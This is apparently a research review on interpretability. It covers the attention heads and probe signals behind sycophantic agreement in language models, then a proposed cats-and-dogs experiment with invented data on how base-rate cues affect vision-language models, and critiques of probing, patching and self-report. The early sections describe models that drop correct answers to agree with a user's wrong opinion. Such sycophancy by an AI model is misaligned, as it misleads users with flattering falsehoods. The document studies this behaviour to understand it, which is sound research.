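Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used a different control to separate the user's opinion from the model's upcoming answer. They chose questions that a model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after the user named a wrong option. Suppose the correct answer is "(D) Helium" and the user says "B", which is hydrogen. The control prompt contains no opinion but swaps the letters of the two options, so the correct answer becomes B. The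 model's answer changes from D to B with either prompt, but the user's opinion causes the change only in the first.

They then copied activations at the last position from the original prompt into each of the other two, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the original preference for D returned. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying began to restore the answer in the opinion prompt at around layer 12, but had almost no effect on the letter-swapped prompt before layer 17. So between those layers, the last position holds something that comes from the opinion and affects the answer but is not yet the answer.

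A small set of attention heads in the early and middle layers carries most of this information. Replacing the outputs of four of them reduced agreement to 13.5% on questions chosen so that agreement started at 100%. Switching off a single head raised accuracy by up to 44 points when the user had stated a wrong opinion, and lowered it by at most 6 points when the user had stated none. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern, but the effect was spread over more heads.

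These heads do not depend on shared wording between the opinion and the answer. When the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of giving its name or letter, eight of the ten most important heads were the same. Eight of ten were also the same when the models answered trivia questions without options. In all three models, descriptions led to agreement more often than letters did, so the presence of the answer word cannot explain the effect. But a description can still activate the concept of hydrogen in the model.

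Chen and colleagues tested what the early heads carry by copying their outputs into an unrelated trivia question. This raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as copying the outputs of the later heads that retrieve answers. The early heads therefore seem to carry mainly a reference, something like "the option the user chose", which means little without the original prompt.

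When the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Llama relied on partly different attention heads than when the user stated an opinion. Four of the ten most important heads were the same in both cases, and the correlation between heads' effects was only 0.27. Several of the other heads encoded the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it. Gemma changed its answer too rarely after this kind of pushback for the researchers to analyse the effect.

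We can't tell from the route whether the model treats the opinion as evidence or as a request, because information about the user's choice has to reach the answer in either case. Many of the same heads were already active in Llama's base model when the prompt asserted a wrong answer. In the instruction-tuned version, the ten strongest had more than twice the effect, while the heads that retrieve answers had hardly changed. Post-training may have taught the model to please users, to make better use of what they say, or both.

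The same caution applies to an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, who removed 1,000 weights from two open models. They chose the weights using only examples of sycophancy, but removing them also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, while leaving their general abilities largely intact. This shows that sycophancy and accepting corrections share parts of the model, which might simply be the parts that register an asserted answer.

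In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) claims more direct evidence that a model's beliefs stay the same. In twelve open models, many of the attention heads that best distinguish wrong opinions from correct ones also distinguish false statements from true ones. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts hardly changed (69% and 70%).

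Chen and colleagues object that attention heads found by comparing correct and incorrect opinions probably reflect truthfulness rather than the opinion. This objection does not undermine the claim that the model represents the user's error. A bigger problem is that the comparison averages over all wrong opinions, and Gemma rejected most of them, so the signal could come mainly from the opinions it rejected. To show that the model still represents the error when it agrees with the user, Pandey would need to find an equally clear signal in those cases.

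### When wording passes for an internal state

Probe results are also harder to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because the probe may detect what the model has just written. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four such models in conversations where a user shared a personal story and suggested a wrong answer. In one conversation, the user mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village. The model favoured the correct answer until it wrote a sentence about the village, and then favoured the user's answer.

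To find sentences like this, Duszenko restarted the reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. If the share of correct final answers was much lower after the sentence, it counted as a sycophantic anchor. If the share was much higher, it counted as a correct anchor. Probes then had to tell the two kinds apart from the activation at the end of the sentence. A text-only baseline tried to do the same from word frequencies. With a minimum difference of 20 percentage points, the results were:

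| Model | Probe | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

Only the Llama probe did much better than a baseline that counted words. Without that baseline, all four probes would look like detectors of an inner tendency to agree. In the Llama model, the word "user" was ten times as common in sycophantic anchors as in correct ones. A rule based only on such keywords did little better than chance, but that doesn't rule out wording as an explanation, since the full word counts did much better.

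The Llama result is the best evidence here for information beyond the wording, though a classifier that understood whole sentences might narrow the gap. Duszenko suggests that Falcon's missing signal lies in a part of the network the probe did not read. The data fit a simpler explanation just as closely, that the probe picked up the wording less well than the text classifier did.

Wording also complicates the claim that sycophancy builds up during reasoning. Probe accuracy rose from 55–68% at the end of the prompt to 73–78% at the end of the anchor sentence. The model had written that sentence by then, so the words alone could have made the probe more accurate, even if the model's inclination to agree had not changed. A text-only baseline at the same positions would show how much of the rise the words explain.

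## One experiment that combines the controls

Most experiments on expectation in models use only some of these controls, so their results fit more than one explanation. Suppose researchers tell an open-weight model that 80% of the pictures in a collection show dogs, and the model then calls more of the pictures dogs. To find out why, they need conditions in which the explanations predict different results.

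### The model and the pictures

Gemma 3 27B would suit the experiment because its picture positions cannot attend to later text, and putting text before the picture has little effect on its accuracy. When Abhinandan and colleagues moved the question from after the picture to before it, the share of question groups that Gemma answered entirely correctly changed by only 0.6 percentage points. The same move lowered Qwen2.5-VL 7B's share by 17.5 points and made LLaVA-1.5 answer "Yes" to everything, which would make LLaVA-1.5 useless for comparing early and late cues.

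The background must not reveal which animal is in the image. Dong and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by building many of their questions in sets of four, in which each of two tools appears in one situation that it improves and one that it makes worse. In this experiment, the researchers can paste one cat and one dog into the same indoor scene and the same outdoor scene. A hundred such sets give 200 dog images and 200 cat images. Pasting need not distort the results, since Vankadaru and DuTell found that cutting out an object and pasting it back at its original size did not change the log-odds.

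### The prompts

Each prompt has five parts:

1. A sentence announces that the question will probably be about the animal, or probably about the background.
2. A sentence gives the base rate, for example "80% of these pictures show dogs and 20% show cats."
3. The picture is clear, blurred or plain grey.
4. A sentence of the same length says in which months people took the pictures.
5. A question asks for a one-word answer.

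In half the prompts, the second and fourth parts change places, so the base rate comes after the picture. Three base rates, two announcements, two cue positions and three picture qualities make 36 conditions.

The 20%, 50% and 80% sentences differ only in their numbers. The 50% sentence is the neutral cue. It names both animals, so it draws as much attention to them as the other two do.

The researchers run every prompt twice, once with a question about the animal and once with a question about the background, so they can measure the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" even when the model expected a question about the background. The model can't learn that the announcements are unreliable or that half the animals are cats, because it starts afresh with every prompt. People in the same experiment would soon notice both.

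The grey picture shows what the cue does when there is no animal. Leaving the picture out would also remove the positions the researchers want to measure. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses blank images for the same reason. Pictures of chairs provide a second comparison.

### The measurements

The main measure is the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" in the model's answer. The researchers also train two probes to tell cats from dogs, using only prompts with the neutral cue. One reads the picture's positions halfway through the network, and the other reads the answer position three-quarters of the way through. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Vankadaru and DuTell found that evidence from the picture reached the answer position at 59% of the network's depth, between the depths of the two probes.

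Finally, the researchers swap the picture's activations between cued and neutral runs. They do this at all the picture's positions in every layer because, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues point out, visual information is spread over hundreds of positions.

The grey picture also allows a test of whether the cue and the picture simply add up. If they do, the log-odds for a cued picture should be

L(cue, picture) = L(cue, blank) + L(neutral, picture) − L(neutral, blank)

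The last term prevents the model's general preference for one answer from counting twice. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, applied this formula to pictures paired with text that supported a different answer. They degraded both in six steps and predicted the answers to each combination from the answers to the picture alone and the text alone. The formula worked much better when they gave the picture and the text separate weights. It then explained 69% to 86% of the variation, depending on the model, and adding an interaction term barely improved it. So if the unweighted formula fails, it may only need separate weights.

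### What each explanation predicts

Expectations could plausibly change what a model represents. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) found in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* that putting text before a picture improved what the picture's positions encoded, as measured by three visual tasks, but they did not vary how probable anything was.

The table shows what should happen when the stated share of dogs rises from 20% to 80%. The cue comes before the picture unless otherwise noted.

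| Measure | Changed representation | Selective attention | Response bias | Added cue content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer log-odds, cats and dogs | Rise | No consistent rise | Rise equally for both | Rise equally, if the model uses the content |
| Answer log-odds, blank picture | Little or no rise | No rise | Rise as much as for animals | Rise as much as for animals, if used |
| d' of answers | May change | Changes | Same | Same |
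| Cue's effect when the background is announced | About the same | Different | Same | Same |
| Cue after the picture | Effect through the picture's positions disappears | Effect can persist | Effect persists | Effect through the picture's positions disappears |
| Input probe, average score | Rises for animals, not for blanks or chairs | No consistent rise | Same | Rises for everything |
| Input probe, d' | May change | May change | Same | Same |
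| Answer probe | Follows the input probe | d' changes | Average rises, d' stays the same | Average rises if used, d' stays the same |
| Cued prompt, neutral picture activations | Effect shrinks | Effect shrinks if the model marks the animal at the picture's positions | Effect remains | Effect shrinks if the model uses the content |
| Neutral prompt plus the cue's average change for blanks | No effect | No effect | No effect | Same effect as inserting the cued picture activations |

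The predictions for selective attention assume that the cue changes how much the model uses the animal, regardless of which animal is more probable. A model might instead attend specifically to dog-like features, which could also raise the log-odds of "dog". Researchers can test for this by freezing the attention weights at every position after the picture. Freezing them only at the answer position would not be enough, because information from the picture can also reach the answer through the question's positions. This is presumably why, when Abhinandan and colleagues put the question last, blocking the answer position's attention to the picture did not reduce accuracy.

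More than one explanation can be true at once, so the researchers should also estimate how much of the effect each one accounts for.

### A worked example with invented data

All the numbers in this example are invented. They are averages for blurred pictures when the animal is announced and the cue comes before the picture. The probe scores are in standard deviations among pictures of the same animal.

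| Invented data | 20% dogs | 50% dogs | 80% dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer log-odds, dogs | −0.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Answer log-odds, cats | −2.1 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| Answer log-odds, blank | −1.1 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| d' of answers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Input probe, dogs | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Input probe, cats | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Input probe, blank | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| d' of input probe | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
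| d' of answer probe | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The answer log-odds rise by 2.4 from the 20% cue to the 80% cue for both dogs and cats, compared with 2.77 for an ideal observer. If the log-odds for each animal have a standard deviation of 1.5, the model calls 8% of cats dogs after the 20% cue and 58% after the 80% cue. But d' stays at 1.2, so the cue changes the criterion (c) but not sensitivity.

The log-odds for the blank picture rise by 2.3, almost as much. For a dog after the 80% cue, the additive formula predicts 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.0, or 2.1, which is the observed value. The cue's effect therefore hardly depends on what the picture shows, which is evidence against the idea that the cue changes how the model represents the animal.

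The input probe's scores rise by 0.6 for dogs, cats and blank pictures. Suppose they rise by the same amount for chairs. Added cue content predicts this pattern, so the rise for dogs and cats need not contradict the previous conclusion.

The swaps test whether this content affects the answer. Suppose the answer log-odds rise by 2.1 with cued prompts and neutral picture activations, and by 0.2 with neutral prompts and cued picture activations. The remaining 0.1 appears only when both change. Adding the cue's average change for blank pictures to the neutral runs also raises the log-odds by 0.2, so the model uses the added content, but only slightly. Lietzow and colleagues also report how often a swap reverses the answer. That measure would barely detect an effect this small, because a rise of 0.2 reverses only about 4% of answers here.

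Selective attention still has to be ruled out. Freezing the attention weights after the picture leaves 2.0 of the base rate's 2.1 effect on the log-odds. Announcing the background instead of the animal lowers the d' of the answers from 1.2 to 0.9, but the base rate still raises the log-odds by 2.3. Relevance therefore affects this model, but it isn't how the base rate changes the log-odds. When the cue comes after the picture, its effect is 2.5, and the picture's activations stay the same because a later cue can't change them.

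The base rate mainly biased the model's answer. Cue content added at the picture's positions accounts for about a twelfth of the effect, and there is no sign that the cue changed how the model represented cats or dogs.

### A result that remains ambiguous

A second invented data set has the same answers for cats and dogs as the first, and its input probe has the same d'. The table compares the rise from the 20% cue to the 80% cue in the two data sets.

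| Invented data | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Answer log-odds, cats and dogs | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Answer log-odds, blank | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Input probe, cats and dogs | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Input probe, chairs | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Input probe, blank | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cued prompt, neutral picture activations | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Neutral prompt, cued picture activations | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Neutral prompt plus average change for blanks | 0.2 | 0.4 |

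Response bias cannot explain all of the second data set, because the picture's positions carry almost half the effect. The cue may have made the model represent both animals as more dog-like, which would explain why the input probe's scores rise three times as much for animals as for blank pictures.

But the result could also come from added cue content. A plain grey picture is unlike almost anything in the model's training data, so attention heads may copy less from the cue at its positions than at those of a photograph. The average change for blanks would then underestimate the added content. Scores for the chairs rise by an amount halfway between the other two, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

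The small rise in the answers for blank pictures is not decisive either. Suppose the model gives "dog" and "cat" a combined probability of only 22% after a blank picture, because it is more likely to answer that there is no animal. Laubrock left conditions out of the statistical comparisons when the two answers had a combined probability below 30%, and by that rule the 0.8 should be left out too.

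Testing photographs so blurred that no probe can tell the cats from the dogs would be more useful than testing more cats and dogs, which would make these numbers more precise but not show which explanation is right. If the blurred photographs' input probe scores also rose by 0.6, the effect would not require a recognisable animal, and added cue content would be the better explanation. If they rose by 0.4, as the chairs' scores did, the result would still be ambiguous.

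### Making a null result informative

In the first data set, the cue did not change d'. That result is informative only if the experiment could have detected a change large enough to matter, so the researchers have to decide beforehand how large that is. A limit of 0.3 is well above the average changes of 0.13 and 0.16 that Laubrock found after merely adding a base-rate sentence or reversing the answer options. When d' is 1.2, an increase of 0.3 would raise an unbiased observer's accuracy from 73% to 77%.

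The researchers can conclude that there is no important change if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side of the estimate. If the true change is zero, the estimate itself falls within 1.645 standard errors of zero 90% of the time. To have a 90% chance of a clear null result, the researchers therefore need a standard error of at most

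0.3 / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.09

A hypothetical interval from −0.13 to 0.09 would meet this standard, while one from −0.1 to 0.5 would leave the question open. Vankadaru and DuTell make the same distinction. They compared the depth at which evidence from the picture reached the answer position when the answer followed the picture and when it followed the expectation. They detected no difference in any model, but the widest interval ran from −0.21 to 0.13 of the network's depth. This exceeded their limit of 0.10, so they did not claim that the depths were the same.

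Interpreting a null result also requires evidence that the measurement works, so Vankadaru and DuTell included blurred pictures with the object restored. For cats and dogs, researchers could reduce the blur until the d' of the answers rises by 0.3, then check that the input probe detects the improvement.

The experimenters should choose the main blur level in a pilot study with other pictures, so that d' is between about 1 and 1.5 after the neutral cue. They also have to apply the blur at the model's input size. For the clear pictures, d' will probably be close to its ceiling, which is 3.97 with 200 pictures of each animal. Those pictures can therefore show whether the cue still moves the log-odds, but not whether it improves d'.

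Each base rate needs several wordings, say six, half with dogs first and half with cats first. Each question needs both answer orders. The researchers should keep all versions of a picture, and all four pictures in a set, on the same side of the probes' train-test split. Otherwise a probe could succeed by recognising a particular dog. They should also resample whole sets, as well as the wordings, to calculate confidence intervals.

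Without the blanks and chairs, this comes to 230,400 prompts. That is manageable because each prompt needs only a one-word answer, and the model can reuse its calculations for prompts that begin the same way. The researchers should write down their predictions and exclusion rules before they start. Of the 19 tests that Vankadaru and DuTell specified in advance, seven failed and seven had mixed results across models. Those results would have been easy to overlook if they had chosen their tests afterwards.

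### A version for closed models

If a model is available only through a company's interface, researchers usually can't read or swap its activations. They can still vary the base rate, the announced task and the quality of the picture. At a minimum, they need equal numbers of cats and dogs, all three base rates in at least two wordings, both answer orders, a blank picture, and a change in blur to show that they could have detected a change in d'.

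If an interface doesn't return usable probabilities, the researchers can ask the model for a rating from 1 (certainly a cat) to 6 (certainly a dog) and calculate d' from the AUC of the ratings.

Cue position is less useful with closed models, because outsiders may not know which positions can attend to which, and the model may reason before it answers. In their tests, Vankadaru and DuTell could not turn off reasoning in Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the lowest reasoning setting available for GPT-6.1 Sol was "low".

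Free-form answers can also be hard to classify. In the same tests, 10% to 12% of the replies to clear pictures matched neither the expected answer nor the one the picture supported. Vankadaru and DuTell left these replies out, then repeated the analysis twice, counting them once in favour of the expectation and once in favour of the picture. The effect of picture clarity was reliable in all three analyses. In GPT-6.1 Sol, the effect of the expectation was no longer reliable when the unmatched replies were counted in favour of the picture. Asking for a rating or one of two words should reduce the problem, but researchers should still report how many replies they could not classify.

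This version can show whether a base rate moves the criterion, changes d' or has a different effect when the animal is relevant, but not where in the model the effect arises. The two invented data sets have identical answers for cats and dogs, so a behavioural test could distinguish them only by the answers to the blank pictures, which were unreliable in the second data set.

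## What behaviour and internal measurements cannot settle

With enough pictures, researchers could make the estimates in such an experiment as precise as they liked, but some objections about what the measurements mean would remain.

### A prior can enter at any stage

The objection to relying on answers alone has two premises:

1. The log-odds of a model's answer depend only on the sum of the evidence and the prior.
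2. The model can add the prior at any stage without changing the sum.

It follows that answers cannot reveal where the prior entered. For the blurred bird on the pirate's shoulder, the evidence contributed log 5, or 1.6, towards "eagle", and the prior contributed −log 20, or −3.0. If the brackets contain what the model represents at the picture's positions, the two possibilities are

prior added at the picture: (1.6 − 3.0) + 0 = −1.4

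prior added at the answer: (1.6) − 3.0 = −1.4

If the same is true for every picture, d' and the criterion are also identical, as in Witt and colleagues' Müller-Lyer illusion example.

Real networks do more than add, but that doesn't make their answers more informative about where the prior acts. Suppose the later layers pass on only half of the signal from the picture. A prior of −3.0 at the picture then has the same effect as a prior of −1.5 at the answer. We could tell the two apart only if we already knew how strong the model's prior was.

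Researchers have evidence besides a model's answers. By moving the cue after the picture and swapping the picture's activations between runs with and without the cue, they can show whether a prompted expectation works through the picture's positions. These methods are less help with learned expectations, because an experimenter cannot move a learned expectation to a later position or record a run without it.

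Some learned expectations may enter very early. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) decodes the most probable next word at each layer, using a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. A preference for common words is a prior, and it seems to be present before the model has used much of the context. However, the lens itself might produce this preference. It is trained to match the final output, and when an activation contains little information, a common word is the most likely match. Gupta and colleagues report that further tests of the lens support their interpretation, but what someone can decode at a layer may still differ from what the model uses there.

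### Decodable information and used information

Probes are open to the objection that their results don't show what information the model used. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but later layers may not use it. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that the model can extract but the probe cannot.

How well a probe can read information from part of a network may not match how much that part affects the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, even though probes recovered little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

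The direction a probe learns doesn't settle the question either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a truth probe into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. The features that best matched the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour. The researchers had to remove features to find out which ones did.

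Comparing a probe with the model's answers can also mislead. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe of the final layer identified the correct value in 73.9% of the trials that a model had answered wrongly, where chance was about 2%. The paper takes this as support for the idea that the information was present but not used. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample to this kind of inference. In the pirate example, it would be a model that always answers "parrot" but gives "eagle" a higher score when the bird is an eagle than when it isn't. A probe would easily outperform the model's answers, yet the information has reached the scores and only the threshold is wrong. To show that information was lost before the scores, researchers would have to compare the probe with the best possible decoder of the scores on the same trials.

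If changing a piece of information inside the model changes its answer, that shows that the model can use the information. The experiment with cats and dogs combines probes with swaps for this reason. But the swaps don't show that the model normally uses the information, because some interventions work by activating a pathway that is inactive when the model runs undisturbed.

### Interventions that activate an idle route

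Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It receives a number x and has three hidden units, with the values x, 0 and x. Its output is

0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3)

which equals x. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no influence on the output. Unit 2 could influence the output but is always zero. Only unit 3 does any work.

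Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1, which gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1), and wants to patch in information from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). The experimenter patches the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally, rather than replacing whole units. The average of those two units is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second, so the patch raises both by 2. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the run on 5, even though the network uses neither unit in ordinary runs, because the difference in unit 1 between the two runs causes the patch to activate unit 2.

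Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. They gave it sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They then optimised a direction in one layer's MLP, the component that processes each position separately, to make the model name John instead. Patching this direction removed 46.7% of the log-odds in favour of the right name. When they left out the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the figure fell to 13.5%. Replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, with effects of 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%, where anything above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

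Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and treat such effects as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that leaving out the disconnected part is a bad test. They calculate that in the small network it would reduce the effect of patching unit 3, the genuine route, to 20%. That figure holds only if the shortened direction is not restored to its original length. If it is restored, patching unit 3 keeps its full effect, but so does patching the misleading direction. The test therefore fails to separate the genuine route from the misleading direction in this network, as Wu and colleagues say, though for a different reason from theirs. Replacing units 1 and 2 completely does separate them, because the output then stays at 1.

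They also doubt that GPT-2 provides a real example, since patching the MLP direction changed the name the model chose in at most 4.2% of cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this dispute by planting idle routes, which no test prompt activated, in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They then optimised a direction to switch the model between "he" and "she". For three of the four kinds of planted route, 81% to 100% of the successful patches relied mainly on that route. Measuring how far a patched activation was from normal ones didn't expose these cases, and the misleading patches were often closer to normal than the genuine ones.

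In models without planted routes, Liu and Chen found no sign of the problem when they replaced whole activations, and hardly any with average-difference vectors. Replacing whole activations therefore seems safer than searching for a direction that makes a model output "parrot", since the search might find a route that no real expectation uses. But replacement also creates a combination of values that no single prompt produced, and Liu and Chen's test mostly missed abnormalities of that kind. It caught 80% to 94% of the misleading patches that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those that only combined normal values in an unusual way.

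### Is there a line between perceiving and deciding?

The most fundamental objection would apply even if every measurement were perfect:

1. The claim that a cue changed the representation and not the decision assumes a line between representing the input and deciding on an answer.
2. Every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, and what it adds can describe the input and favour an output at the same time.
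3. Nothing in the design makes one layer or component the line.

If all this is right, there may be no fact that makes the claim true or false. Some of Firestone and Scholl's critics raised a similar objection in the human case.

The way language models learn supports the second premise. Training makes a model predict the next token at every position in a text, so the activation at the word "eagle" has to both represent the word and help predict what follows it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that in Gemma 2, the features that helped predict words further ahead were mainly those that helped predict the next word. The information later positions get about the eagle may therefore be largely a by-product of an earlier prediction.

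The best evidence for a line comes from *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), which applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions in four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each model, the ranking of the options settled abruptly at one layer, between 56% and 80% of the way through the network. In a Qwen model, the lens's accuracy on one test jumped from 26% to 87% at that layer and then hardly changed. Fine-tuning two of the models did not move the layer.

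However, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal define the layer as the one with the largest improvement in the eventual answer's rank, so every model must have one. In Llama, accuracy rose by another 14 to 17 points after that layer on three of the four tests. The jump was also sharper when the options had letters or ordinary digits than when they had Roman numerals, which suggests that the layer is partly where the model converts a choice into a label. The lens read only the answer position, so the result is weak evidence of when the model finishes representing the question. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes four stages of processing, but it describes the boundaries between them as fuzzy and allows that several stages can occur at once.

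Parts of a model with separate functions need not be in separate layers, though. Research on modularity, the division of a system into such parts, looks for other kinds of boundary. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) identified the most important neurons for 46 tasks in six models. Tasks from the same domain, such as language or social reasoning, shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. For every domain, most of these neurons were in the same middle and late layers.

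Such specialisation doesn't show that a model has what Fodor described, a perceptual system that beliefs cannot influence. A component can handle only one kind of information and still be open to outside influence, as McGee and Blank (2024) point out in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*. They found attention heads in BERT and GPT-2 that specialise in particular grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. In six of seven cases, these heads gave less weight to the correct word when the sentence was implausible, as in "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor." Knowledge of what guides usually do had affected the analysis of the grammar. These were small models, and attention weights don't show what the heads passed on, but the result doesn't support the idea that specialised parts are closed to outside influence.

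Whether a network looks modular also depends on whether researchers examine neurons or directions that are each spread over many neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses a standard test from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs only one function and damage to another part impairs only the other. In one kind of recurrent network, removing sets of directions produced a double dissociation between two tasks, but removing groups of neurons did not.

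To look for a line between perceiving and deciding, researchers could search for one set of directions whose removal lowers d' but leaves the effect of a stated base rate intact, and another whose removal weakens the base-rate effect but leaves d' intact. Finding both would be good evidence that the model processes evidence and prior separately. It would not prove that the first set is perception, because a decision process could also separate them.

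The best reply to the objection is to ask whether the sentence about dogs changed how well the activations at the picture's positions, halfway through the network, separate dogs from cats. This narrower question has an answer whether or not perceiving and deciding are distinct in the model. Developers also need that answer when choosing which activations a monitor should read.

But the narrower question may have different answers at different layers, and nothing determines which layer shows how the model "saw" the picture. Even if the cue leaves dogs and cats equally distinct, it may change how the model represents their size or colour. Comparisons with human perception also become weaker. In people, visual illusions show that how things look can differ from what the viewer believes, but nobody has identified an accepted counterpart of that difference in a transformer.

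### Asking the model

If we asked a model whether the bird looked like a parrot or the model just assumed it was one, it would probably answer fluently, but we would have little reason to treat that answer as a measurement.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences in which only one sentence was grammatical. It compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences with the model's answers when asked which was better. Both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence, but they agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

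They then tested whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a very similar model, such as one that differed only in its random starting point. They found no such advantage. Using a very similar model matters because a model resembles itself more than it resembles other models, so its answers could match its own probabilities best even without introspection.

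Knowledge of grammar is a lasting property of a model, so this failure doesn't show that models cannot report temporary states. Concept injection suggests that they can sometimes detect a disturbance, usually without identifying it. Asking about a temporary state can also interfere with measuring it. *Don't Ask* compared models' ratings of states such as happiness with probe scores taken before and after the rating question. Where ratings and scores were reliably related, scores taken before the question explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings, and scores taken after it explained 13.6%.

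Asking for the rating also moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from their values after an ordinary user message. Asking about the length of the previous reply moved them just as far, so part of the shift may come from content that any such request adds to the activations, rather than from a change in anything like happiness. Either way, a rating mostly reflects the model's activations after the question. Asking whether the bird looked like a parrot has the further problem of mentioning a parrot. Even a model with perfect access to its own activations could not report whether it had perceived something or decided it unless the two were distinct.

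### From small open models to frontier models

Most experiments that read or altered activations used fairly small open models, because outsiders cannot inspect the activations of the leading commercial models. Song and colleagues left out commercial models because most don't provide logits.

Small models can be a poor guide to larger ones. In Han and colleagues' study, GPT-2 showed only a broad division between language and everything else, whereas models of 24 to 123 billion parameters also separated three kinds of reasoning. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found that models on the scale of GPT-2 do little to prepare information specifically for later positions, but that larger ones do more. If this trend continues, frontier models may do more to prepare the answer at the input positions than the models studied so far, which would make it even harder to separate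 representing the input from deciding on the answer.

Differences other than size also matter. When Liu and Chen kept the most obvious directions out of their search, about 30% of the successful patches on a grammar task showed signs of an idle route in Qwen2.5-7B, but none did in Pythia-6.9B, which is almost the same size. A finding about one open model may therefore not apply to another, let alone to a much larger model with an undisclosed design.

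Researchers can check behavioural results directly, as Vankadaru and DuTell did with three commercial models, but similar answers don't show that expectations work the same way inside the models. Developers could test whether they do by running the experiment with cats and dogs on a frontier model, and they could publish the results without releasing the model's weights. A swap requires the same kind of access to activations as Lindsey's injection experiments on Claude did.
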